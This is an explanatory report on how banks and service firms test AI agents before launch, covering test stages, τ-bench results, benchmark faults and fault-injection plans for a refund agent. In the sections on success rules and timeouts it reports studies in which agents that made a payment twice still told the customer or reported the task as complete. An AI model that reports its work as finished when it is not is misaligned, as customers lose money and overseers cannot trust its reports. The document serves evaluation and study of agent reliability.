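# Testing AI agents before launch in customer service and financial operations

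## What is being tested, and at which stages?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that searches customer records, changes an address or issues a payment instruction. Companies now use agents in customer service and finance for work such as refunds, card disputes, debt arrangements, payments and bookkeeping. They test an agent before launch to find out whether it does this work correctly before giving it authority to work alone.

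The system under test includes more than the language model. A bank that buys a model from a supplier adds instructions, tools, access rights, spending limits and rules for passing cases to staff, and a change to any of these can change what happens to a customer. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Mills (2026) argued that as models improve, assurance has to cover the whole system: the model, its data, the work around it and the people accountable for the outcome.

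### Agents, scripts and workflows

A workflow is one repeatable type of business work, with its own rules, systems and definition of a correct result. Examples are handling card disputes and changing customers' addresses. A firm can automate the same workflow in different ways. A scripted chatbot matches the customer's message to a prepared answer, which for a disputed payment is usually a link to a form. A fixed automation follows a sequence of steps that a programmer wrote, and stops when a case does not fit. An agent works out the sequence of steps for each case.

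The US bank BNY has tried both of the last two on the same problem. According to Microsoft's *The Making of a Frontier Firm*, BNY staff used to repair thousands of payments a day by hand because they had missing country codes or malformed addresses. The bank first tried bots that followed a script through every screen, but its mix of old and new systems made the scripts so hard to maintain that, in one manager's words, "the humans were effectively doing two jobs instead of one". BNY then built an agent that reads the address, calls a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and submits the corrected payment to a person for review.

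Vendors apply the word "agentic" loosely, sometimes to old rules-based systems. Mills reserves the term for systems that decide how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person. These systems vary in autonomy, which Mills describes by the role left to humans. People may operate the AI as a tool, plan and act alongside it, guide it as consultants, approve the actions it prepares, or only observe it as it works within limits they set beforehand.

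A tester can check every path through a script because the number of paths is finite. An agent can take different steps on the same case from one day to the next, so a tester learns less from a single correct run of an agent than from one of a script.

### One dispute, step by step

Take an imaginary bank whose agent handles 100,000 card disputes and refunds a month, and may refund up to £500 without approval. One evening a customer writes that a hotel has charged her card £180 twice. A correct run might go like this:

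1. **Identity check.** The agent asks the bank's login system to confirm who is writing. Until that succeeds it has no access to the account.
2. **Records.** It pulls the card transactions and finds two charges from the hotel. It has to establish that both have settled, since hotels often place a temporary hold that disappears by itself, and a refund of a hold would hand the customer £180 she never paid.
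3. **Policy.** It looks up the bank's rules on duplicate charges: the deadline for a claim, the evidence the customer must supply, and whether she has to approach the hotel first.
4. **Decision.** It can refund, refuse, ask for more information or pass the case to a member of staff. The claim meets the rules and £180 is under the limit, so it decides to refund.
5. **Payment.** It sends the payment system an amount, an account and a case reference. If no confirmation comes back, it must find out whether the money moved before it tries again.
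6. **Message.** It tells the customer what it has done and when the money will arrive, then closes the case.

In Mills's terms, the bank's staff are observers for this customer and approvers for anyone claiming more than £500. The agent's final message is a poor guide to whether the case went well, because a polite, accurate-sounding reply can follow a payment that was sent to the wrong account or made twice.

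### Why customers and money raise the stakes

Work is financially material if an error in it could cause a loss, a wrong payment or a false record serious enough to matter to the firm or to the customer. A wrongly refused £60 refund is trivial to a bank but may equal a customer's food budget for a week. The definition includes false records because they cause harm later. For example, a false note that a customer withdrew her dispute could cause her claim to be rejected when she comes back with a receipt.

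Some of these errors are easier to undo than others. The bank can usually take back a credit to its own card account, though it then has to write to the customer to explain. It is much less likely to recover money sent to another bank, because the recipient may withdraw it the same day. A mistaken message can be hard to reverse too, since a customer who reads that she has no claim may never ask again. Mills expects retail finance to use more automation where work is routine and easy to reverse, and stronger controls where an action is high in value or material to the customer.

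A firm is responsible for the results of the AI agents it uses, even when another company supplied the model. Two existing sets of British rules support this. The senior managers regime makes named executives accountable for their areas, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to seek good outcomes for retail customers. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator would apply both to agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). She attributed the new risk mainly to speed, "the ability for something to be done at pace".

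In the running example, suppose the agent misreads a rule that affects one dispute in twenty. A clerk who closes thirty disputes a day and misreads the same rule gets one or two wrong each day, and a colleague may well notice. Because the agent closes about 3,300 a day, it gets roughly 165 wrong, all in the same way. The £500 limit caps the loss from each error but not the total. A bank has most reason to fear repeated errors like these. Independent errors are less alarming because, at one wrong payment per thousand cases, the bank would make 100 a month, costing at most £50,000.

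### What banks let agents do now

Few financial firms in Britain have gone as far as the imaginary bank. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA, drew responses from 196 firms, of which 105 answered detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. 16% used agents to send automated messages to customers, and 34% either did so or planned to in the coming year. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in that year, to initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes.

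These figures describe only the firms that replied, and the two regulators do not present them as a full picture of the sector. The 80% probably also includes some systems that Mills would not call agents. Loose use of the word "agent" is unlikely to explain the low figure for payments, since it would tend to raise that figure.

BNY has nearly 140 "digital employees", each built from several agents and supervised by a person. Besides the payment-repair agent, another agent reads a client's email about an unsettled transfer, pulls records from several systems and drafts a reply for a manager to review. Microsoft reports that payment checks that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools, so it has an interest in reporting good results, and neither figure measures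 how often the agents make mistakes. The bank puts a proposed agent through sixteen review steps before launch.

Much other use is internal. UBS staff use more than 12,700 personal agents, according to *UBS Employees Run 12,700 AI Agents as Bank Automation Accelerates* (2026), from the trade publication PYMNTS. At First Internet Bank of Indiana, agents cut compliance reviews for small-business loans from 8–10 hours to less than one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026). PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026) describes the closest case to the running example, the Canadian bank BMO's plans for agents in card servicing.

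All of these are the bank's own agents. Large US banks are stricter with customers' own agents, which can view accounts but cannot move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

### The stages of testing

A careful bank would go through seven stages to get from a promising model to an agent with authority over refunds, and the last stage continues indefinitely.

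A **benchmark** is a shared set of tasks with fixed scoring, which lets a buyer compare models. In **simulation**, the bank builds its own test from a copy of its systems, filled with invented accounts, and language models that play the customers. **Replay** runs the agent on recorded past cases. The engineering guide *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that teams freeze the inputs, log every step as well as the final answer, and mix in broken tool replies and timeouts. But a recorded customer cannot answer new questions. If the agent asks the hotel guest for a receipt that the original clerk never requested, the record contains no reply.

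In **shadow mode**, the agent works on live cases, but the bank only records its proposed actions while staff or the old system continue to serve the customer. *Releasing AI Features Without Breaking Production* (tianpan.co engineering blog, 2026) estimates that this roughly doubles the cost of running the model, since two systems handle every request, and recommends reserving it for major changes. Agents add another difficulty. After the shadow agent "pays" the £180, it needs a reply from the payment system before it can continue. No payment took place, so the bank has to make up the reply, and the rest of the case is partly a simulation.

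A **canary release** gives the agent a small share of live traffic and automatically switches back to the old system if results worsen. *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment*, AWS's guidance on automated software release, advises teams to trigger the switch deliberately during testing, since an untried procedure may fail in an emergency. Switching back restores the software but does not recover refunds the agent has already paid. It also depends on the problem being detected, and a customer who receives £180 too much seldom reports it.

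**Staged rollout** then gradually widens the agent's role. The bank can raise the share of cases the agent handles, say from 1% to 10% to 50%, or the limit on its authority, say from £50 to £200 to £500. Salesforce, a business software company, planned a four-week staged rollout for its own customer-support agent. **Monitoring** continues after full launch, because products, fraud patterns and customers change, and an agent that passed every earlier test can get worse even if no one has changed it. In the UK survey, only about half of the firms reported ongoing monitoring, although 94% had a firmwide AI policy, set of principles or standard.

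| Stage | Are the customers real? | Do actions take effect? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | No | Only in a test database | The tasks do not resemble the bank's own |
| Simulation | No, a model plays them | Only in test systems | Invented customers and systems behave unlike real ones |
| Replay | Yes, but in the past | No | The record has no answer to a new question |
| Shadow mode | Yes, though others serve them | No | Nobody sees how customers would react to the agent |
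| Canary release | Yes, a small share | Yes | Customers lose money, or the sample is too small to reveal a rare fault |
| Staged rollout | Yes, a growing share | Yes | The bank widens authority before slow complaints arrive |
| Monitoring | Yes, all of them | Yes | Errors build up where nobody looks |

Not every firm uses all seven stages, and the names vary. The tianpan.co guide, for example, treats replay as a kind of shadow mode. The stages are still worth separating because each supplies different evidence. FeatBit, a software vendor, warns in *Offline Eval to Shadow Test to Canary Rollout* that teams that merge them either trust laboratory scores too much or expose users too early.

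### "Real-world testing before deployment"

Advice on agents often calls for real-world testing before deployment, which is close to a contradiction if taken literally. Tests further down the table are more realistic largely because more of their consequences are real. By the canary stage, some customers are already dealing with a deployed agent. If the imaginary bank sends 1% of its traffic to the agent, a system still on trial will decide the disputes of about 1,000 people a month, most of whom will not know it. The software vendor Fini writes in *Phased deployment* that without staging, the first live week becomes a test on "people who did not volunteer for it". This is also true of the customers in a canary, though there are far fewer of them.

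One way around this is to find people who will. Forrester's *Please Test Your AI Agents Like At All* suggests a group of volunteer users, though it concedes that volunteers may be over-eager and unlike the average customer. Where such a group is impossible, it suggests a canary release instead. A bank testing an agent for card disputes can easily recruit its own employees, but it cannot ask them to incur a real overcharge, from a hotel for example. Most would have to act out a dispute, which is simulation with human actors.

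The bank can also test with real customers while limiting the harm. It could start with a £50 limit, allow only refunds that it can reverse, or have a clerk approve every payment during the canary. These precautions are sensible, but each makes the test less informative. Under a £50 limit, the bank learns little about £400 disputes, which may attract more fraud. If a clerk approves each payment, the bank measures the agent and the clerk together, and the result may not hold once the agent works without the clerk.

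A small canary is also poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would appear, on average, once in ten months if the canary handled 1,000 cases a month. At full traffic, the same fault would affect ten customers a month.

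## Why is a good benchmark score not enough?

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that an agent solved in one set-up. A bank deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds needs to know how often the agent will mishandle the bank's own cases, and what the mistakes will cost. A benchmark score gives neither figure, even when the tasks are about banking and the scoring is sound.

### How τ-bench works

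The best-known benchmark for customer-service agents is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that sells such agents, launched in June 2024. Each task is a conversation in which a second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The agent has a policy document setting out what it may do, and tools to read and change a database of invented orders or bookings. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that correct handling would have produced, and the agent passes if the two match.

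Under this method, an agent handling the hotel guest in the running example would pass only if her account showed a single £180 credit. An agent that paid her twice would fail, even if it then wrote a reassuring message.

The first tasks covered an online shop and an airline. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an update from May 2026, leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks in the older domains, which makes it hard to tell strong candidates apart.

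### The banking version

In March 2026, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder version set in an imaginary bank. The agent has to search 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens (word fragments), instead of receiving the policy at the start. The documents cover 21 product categories and internal procedures, such as those for disputes and replacement cards. The agent begins with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, so an agent that never finds the right procedure cannot carry it out. Across the 97 tasks, a correct solution draws on an average of 18.6 documents and takes an average of 9.5 tool calls, with the longest taking 33.

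In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and also asks for a higher credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent should request the increase first, but many agents handle the requests in the order the customer made them. In another task, a customer claims that the bank has approved a dispute and asks for the money. The system shows that the dispute is still under review, but many agents pay without checking its status.

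When the benchmark launched, the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. Poor searching explains only part of this low score. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still only 39.7%. By May 2026 Sierra had measured 37.4% for GPT-5.5 without giving it the documents. The newest scores, on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page at the start of December 2026, are 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max, 50.7% for Grok 4.6 and 50.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, and its set-up may differ from Sierra's, so better models may not account for the whole rise.

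The same model can score very differently depending on its set-up. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 18–20% of the tasks with conventional search tools and 24.7% when it could explore the documents as files on a computer. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a memory that kept lessons from earlier attempts, and its average success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. That experiment somewhat overstates the memory's benefit, because after a failure the system received the correct sequence of actions and then faced the same task again. The three researchers also work for the company that makes the memory product. A bank that adds its own instructions, search tools and limits will be running a different system from the ones tested.

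### Solving a task once and solving it every time

All of these scores measure a single attempt or an average over single attempts. The τ-bench family also uses a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the share of tasks an agent solves in all of k independent attempts. Testers estimate it by running each task several times. If an agent succeeds in three of four runs of a task, both runs succeed in three of the six possible pairs, so the task counts as 0.5 towards pass^2. It counts as 0 towards pass^4 because one of the four runs failed.

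Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task. Its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row, called pass^8, is 0.9^8, or 0.43. A second agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8^8 (0.17), or 0.58. A third agent always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, so its average is 90% and its pass^8 is 0.90.

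| Agent | Success on each task | pass^1 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on every task | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| B | 100% on half, 80% on the other half | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| C | 100% on nine-tenths, 0% on the rest | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the imaginary bank's 100,000 monthly cases resembled these tasks, each of the three agents would mishandle 10,000 of them. A pass^8 of 0.43 does not mean that 57% of customers get a wrong result, since the agent normally handles each case once. The agents differ in what the bank can do about their failures. Agent C always fails on the same kinds of case, so the bank can find them in testing and send them to staff. Agent A can fail on any kind of case, so the bank cannot keep its errors from customers this way. Agent A would also treat customers unequally, because if two of them made identical claims, there would be an 18% chance that it got one right and the other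 wrong.

A bank can also learn more from its own tests by repeating each task. If agent B succeeds at a task 80% of the time, it will usually pass a single attempt, but it has only about a 17% chance of passing eight attempts in a row.

Results for coding agents often use pass@k, a more generous measure that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This suits a programmer who can run several attempts and keep the one that works, but a bank cannot do this with refunds.

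On the banking tasks, Sierra found that GPT-5.5 had a pass^4 of 20.6%, against 37.4% for a single attempt. If the model had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^4 would have been only about 2%. So it solves some tasks dependably and others almost never, which makes it more like agents B and C than agent A. But roughly 17 of the 37 percentage points in its single-attempt score came from tasks that it solved in some attempts and failed in others, and many of those would have looked safe after a single run.

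### Other ways to be unreliable

Repeating the same task shows only one kind of unreliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses twelve measures, based on four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The Princeton University group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests used airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant work such as looking things up on the web.

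| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low across all models |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time | Good with faults and formats, uneven with rewording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was, then compared this with the result | Confidence now fits average success better, but does not always separate right answers from wrong ones |
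| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate how serious they were | Newer models break fewer rules |

The researchers measure consistency separately from accuracy. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate, and average the results across tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent solves it in all five attempts or fails it in all five, but only 0.04 if the agent solves it in three of the five. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect consistency score, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy.

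The overall reliability score improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. This is partly because the average excludes safety, where newer models improved noticeably. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out so that good scores elsewhere could not hide rare, severe failures.

Oddly, most models in the robustness tests coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when the same instruction was reworded. In the group's public results, Princeton HAL's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, one agent kept all of its 59.2% accuracy when tools failed but only 84% of it when instructions were reworded. Another, with 83.1% accuracy, kept 93% after rewording. The tests covered only some of the tool faults that occur in practice, so a bank can't assume from these results that an agent will check whether a payment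 went through before retrying it.

The most common rule violation across all models was a wrong charge or refund, which is probably the most relevant finding for a bank. Rabanser and colleagues rated most violations as low or moderate in severity, but they used a language model to produce those ratings and tested only one agent set-up per benchmark. The airline results are also based on only 26 tasks, compared with 50 in the original set.

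### Faulty tasks and faulty answer keys

Amazon researchers had found errors in the other 24 airline tasks. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the original airline and shop tasks by hand. Wrong answer keys had capped the achievable score at roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop. In one task, the airline's policy allowed compensation for a delay only if the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the key expected the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task.

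Many instructions were also vague. In 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks, they left out a detail the simulated customer needed. For example, a customer might ask to pay with "the credit card" while having two on file, when the answer key accepted only one of them.

Correcting the tasks changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original airline tasks, and GPT-5 came last with 45.3%, behind Qwen3 (49.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (51.3%). On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (72.1%) and Qwen3 (58.5%). Some of the rise came from clearer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer. Even so, a firm choosing a model by the original scores could have rejected the best of the three.

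Faults in a benchmark can also inflate scores. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the airline tasks with an agent that returned only empty replies. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, so the correct result is an unchanged database. The grader therefore gave an empty reply the same credit as a justified refusal.

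Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a benchmark. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should pass the agent only if it has solved the task. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked, seven failed the first condition and seven failed the second.

A much larger audit, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged a major fault, meaning one that makes a task unsolvable, in 25.7% of them. The share was 20.6% for tasks that involve agents and tools, and 38.4% for professional work.

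These percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the auditing agent raises false alarms. In a test with an earlier Claude model, it found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of one coding benchmark had independently fixed. Only 58% of its findings clearly matched that list, though some of the rest were real faults that the maintainers had missed. Even if only half of the major faults were real, about one task in eight would still be defective.

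A benchmark score can also mislead if test tasks have leaked to the agent. According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, Princeton removed one agent's results from its leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples that came with the agent included tasks from the test.

The banking tasks appear to be more reliable. Shi and colleagues had two people who had not written the tasks check each one, and later reviewed the agents' runs for shortcuts. Agents with no access to the documents passed only about 2% of the tasks. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the company has also repaired the older airline, shop and telecom tasks, partly in response to the Amazon audit. Scores from before and after the repairs are therefore not directly comparable.

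### What firms do instead

Many firms seem to have launched their agents without any benchmark. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. The main survey results come from the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot. Of the 69 that gave a field of use, 44% named finance and banking.

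Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 (75%) evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as any curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams therefore used neither a public benchmark nor one of their own, and relied on comparisons between versions, user feedback and monitoring. The other five had built a benchmark set, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

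The teams' reasons were mostly practical. Regulated fields had little public data, and collecting and labelling cases took months. Some suppliers configured the agent differently for each client, so no single test would fit them all. For some work, the right answer became clear only later. An AI agent's mistake in insurance, for instance, might show up as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient.

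This evidence shows what teams did in 2025, not whether it worked. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts and towards the Americas, and 15 teams is a small number. Many of the agents also carried less risk than one that pays refunds, since about half of those in the survey served the firm's own employees. A team whose staff check every draft can perhaps manage without a test set. For an agent that pays customers directly, months of labelling cases may cost much less than discovering its mistakes through losses.

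### What a bank cannot learn from someone else's tasks

A benchmark from the right industry is useful but limited. For a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, Milsom (2025) built a simulated office with client records, shared files and staff chat. Milsom gave an agent 12 tasks of the kind a wealth manager's assistant does, each in two versions, one with a brief prompt and one with detailed instructions. The agent struggled less with arithmetic than with finding the right files, saving results in the right place and delivering them. A quiz on financial calculations would have missed most of these problems. The agent generally did better with detailed instructions. However, the data were invented, the tasks were few and Milsom mainly tested one agent, so the results help a firm decide what to test but don't predict how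 its own agent will do.

A bank's **mix of cases** can greatly change the share that an agent handles correctly. Suppose an agent correctly handles 98% of duplicate charges, 90% of complaints about faulty goods and 50% of suspected frauds. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, it would score 79%. At a bank where these make up 70%, 25% and 5% of disputes, it would get about 94% right. At one where fraud makes up 40% and the other two 30% each, it would get 76% right. The banking version of τ-bench deliberately steers conversations towards awkward situations, so an agent that scores 51% on it may do much better on a real bank's routine work. But its simulated customers are also simpler than real people, so the score could instead overstate how well the agent would do.

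The test does not use the bank's **own rules**. Shi and colleagues generated the test's rules from a single structured list of products and conditions, which kept them consistent with each other. A real bank may have two versions of its dispute policy, one out of date, and a rule that only experienced staff know. A bank cannot tell from a benchmark score what an agent will do when it finds both versions.

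Most benchmarks also ignore the **cost of each error**. Suppose one agent handles 95% of cases correctly, and each of its errors is a needless transfer to staff that costs £4. A second handles 97% correctly, but each of its errors is a £150 overpayment. The second would rank higher on a leaderboard, but over 100,000 cases its errors would cost £450,000, compared with £20,000 for the first. Rabanser and colleagues do grade violations by severity, but they count a severe one only four times as much as a minor one.

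Lastly, an agent in a benchmark works alone, while a bank may have staff approve its payments. The benchmark doesn't measure whether staff would catch the agent's mistakes, which depends on the people, their workload and what they see on the screen.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are cheap compared with a trial with customers, and no customer loses money if the agent fails. Milsom cites a 2025 benchmark of 537 financial research questions on which the best model cost an average of $3.79 per question, so a full run would have cost about $2,000. A firm can also rerun the same tasks whenever a supplier releases a new model, which is useful because a newer model is not always better for a given system. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running because new ones broke their agents.

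Because every candidate model is tested on the same tasks, a bank can use benchmark scores to rule out weak ones early. If one model solves 10% of the banking tasks and another solves 50% with the same tools, the bank has little reason to spend months building a test around the first. Low scores need rechecking when the tasks are faulty or the set-up is poor, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap that large.

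An agent's failures on a benchmark can be more useful than its score. Shi and colleagues found that about 23% of failures on the banking tasks involved inefficient searching or unjustified assumptions, and about 4% came from believing a customer's claim without checking it. A bank can write its own test cases around these patterns and, as the benchmark does, check the final state of the accounts.

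Small score gaps between good models are a poor basis for choosing between them. The first and third models on the December 2026 list are 0.8 percentage points apart, which is less than one task out of 97.

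## What should a test before launch contain?

A test plan for the refund agent needs cases from the bank's own work, a written rule for what counts as correct, deliberate faults, hostile customers, and rehearsals of the controls around the agent. The bank should set its pass marks before it sees any results, and test again whenever it changes the system.

### Choosing the cases

The bank can start by taking disputes from the past year, removing the customers' details and rebuilding each case in a test copy of its systems. These cases will miss rules that few customers have triggered, so the testers also go through the operating procedures and write cases for each rule, ideally one that meets the rule and one that doesn't. If customers have 120 days to report a duplicate charge, one test customer reports on day 119 and another on day 121.

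The clerk's original decision is not always right, so two experienced staff members should each decide what should have happened and settle any differences before the agent runs. If they cannot agree, the policy is probably unclear, and the bank should fix it before giving it to an agent.

A random sample would consist mostly of routine cases. Suppose the bank can run 600 test cases, and one dispute in 200 involves a refund to a new account because the customer has closed the old card. A random sample would contain about three of these, too few to judge how well the agent handles them. The bank can instead test 150 cases of each type, then weight the results by how often each type occurs in practice. The figures below are invented.

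| Type of case | Share of real cases | Correct in 150 tests | Errors a month | Average cost of an error | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate charge | 70% | 98% | 1,400 | £15 | £21,000 |
| Faulty goods | 25% | 92% | 2,000 | £40 | £80,000 |
| Suspected fraud | 4.5% | 80% | 900 | £120 | £108,000 |
| Refund to a new account | 0.5% | 70% | 150 | £400 | £60,000 |

The agent got 85% of the 600 test cases right, but this figure weights all four types equally. To estimate the agent's accuracy on real traffic, the bank multiplies its accuracy on each type by that type's share of real traffic and adds the results: (0.70 × 98) + (0.25 × 92) + (0.045 × 80) + (0.005 × 70), or about 95.6%. The same method applied to costs gives a monthly loss of £269,000. About 62% of that loss comes from the two rarest types, which make up 5% of cases.

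Over-sampling makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for a sample that matches real traffic. But it gives the bank usable results for the cases that cost it most. If fraud later doubles, the bank can recalculate the overall estimate using the new traffic shares without running the tests again.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests, as a starting point rather than a proven threshold, testing an early system on at least 100 examples, including awkward and hostile ones, and on more where the risk is higher. The bank should also keep some cases hidden from the engineers. If they adjust the agent until it passes every case they can see, its score will rise even if it handles other cases no better.

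### Deciding what counts as correct

A success rule is the written test for whether the agent handled one case correctly. For the hotel guest who was charged £180 twice, it might have three parts, all of which the agent must pass:

- **The ledger.** Her account shows exactly one £180 credit for this dispute, and no other account has changed.
- **The required steps.** Before paying, the agent confirmed her identity and checked that both charges had settled.
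- **The message.** The agent told her the right amount and date, and promised nothing that the policy does not allow.

Checking only the ledger is not enough, because an agent that skips the settlement check will still get the right result if both charges happen to have settled. The agent's message is even less reliable on its own. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran 25,930 simulated episodes in which agents used tools that sometimes failed. In the main experiment, agents that had carried out an action twice still reported the task as complete 90% of the time.

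The grading rule should count every payment, not just the final balance. Li treated a double charge as an error even if the agent later refunded it. Li also let delayed requests finish before grading. A bank that checks its ledger as soon as the conversation ends could miss a second refund that arrives a minute later.

The required steps should leave the agent some freedom. For example, it can read the policy before or after the transactions, as long as it reads both before paying. In some cases, the correct result is a refusal or a transfer to staff, and the scoring rule has to give credit for that.

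A program can check the ledger and the steps the agent took. A person or a model judge (a language model that grades conversations against a written standard) has to check the agent's message to the customer. If the bank uses a model judge, it must also check the judge's accuracy.

### Breaking things on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately causing errors in a test to see how the agent responds. Few developers seem to do much of it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) cites a survey of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests covered security, speed, resilience or similar requirements, and most of those were about security.

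Five faults are particularly relevant to refunds:

| Fault | How the tester creates it | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate request | The customer sends the same claim by chat and by email | Pay once and link the two claims |
| Timeout after payment | The test payment system pays but sends no reply | Find out what happened, or pass the case to staff |
| Stale data | The records are a day old and omit a refund the hotel has already made | Get current records before paying |
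| Conflicting policies | A search returns both the current claim deadline and an expired one | Apply the current rule, or ask staff |
| Unavailable system | The card records do not load | Explain the delay and pay nothing |

Timeouts and stale data are ordinary problems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces timeouts to brief service slowdowns, and stale data to stored copies that no longer match the original.

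Faults that produce no error message are often the most dangerous. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested five agents on 120 scenarios covering 12 kinds of fault, including week-old data. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. When agents failed, they rarely crashed and usually accepted a wrong result from a tool and carried on confidently. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests for this separately from timeouts and malformed data, because plausible but wrong results do not trigger ordinary error handling.

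Engineers can also use the AgentCheck software to test a repair. It records the tools' replies during a run, then reruns the agent with one reply altered. After making a change, engineers can repeat the same fault and see whether the failure is gone.

### How one timeout leads to two refunds

Suppose the agent has decided to refund the hotel guest, and the payment system is running slowly.

1. The agent orders a £180 refund, and the order joins a queue.
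2. After 30 seconds without a reply, the agent receives a timeout error.
3. It checks the ledger and finds no refund.
4. It concludes that the order failed and sends another. The system pays this one immediately and confirms it.
5. A minute later, the original order leaves the queue and the system pays another £180.
6. The agent tells the customer that her £180 is on its way, and closes the case.

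The agent checked before trying again, but it checked too early. Li's experiments included a simpler case, where the action had already taken effect and only the reply was lost. The six strongest models could see the result when they checked, and they repeated the action in only 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered a single request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of episodes, and the agents had no error message to warn them.

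Li also proved that checking cannot solve the problem unless the agent knows how long a request might take. If the original order is lost, the agent has to send another at some point to finish the job. If the order is only slow, the agent sees the same thing up to that point, so it will send a duplicate.

Waiting helps most when delays are short and predictable. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait before checking raised the share of episodes without a missing or repeated action from 39% to 99%. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait raised it only from 34% to 84%.

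The better solution is an idempotent payment order, which the bank can repeat without paying twice. The bank's software gives the refund a unique reference, called an idempotency key, and sends it with the order. The payment system stores the key with the result. In step 4, the new order carries the same key as the original, so the system pays the customer £180 for whichever order it processes first and returns the stored result for the other.

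When Li made keys available for every action that was unsafe to repeat, the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. All the remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second. The bank's software, not the model, should therefore create the key and reuse it on each retry. Refunds were already safe to repeat in Li's simulated billing service, so these figures come from other actions, such as charges, emails and support tickets.

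An idempotency key works only within the payment provider's rules, so the bank should test those rules too. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, keys in the older version of its system can expire after 24 hours, and a repeated order then counts as new. Adyen's keys last at least seven days, according to its *API idempotency*. By default, Adyen also stops total refunds from exceeding the original payment, which would block a second £180 refund on a £180 charge but not a second £60 refund on the same charge. A tester should try partial refunds, and retries after the key has expired.

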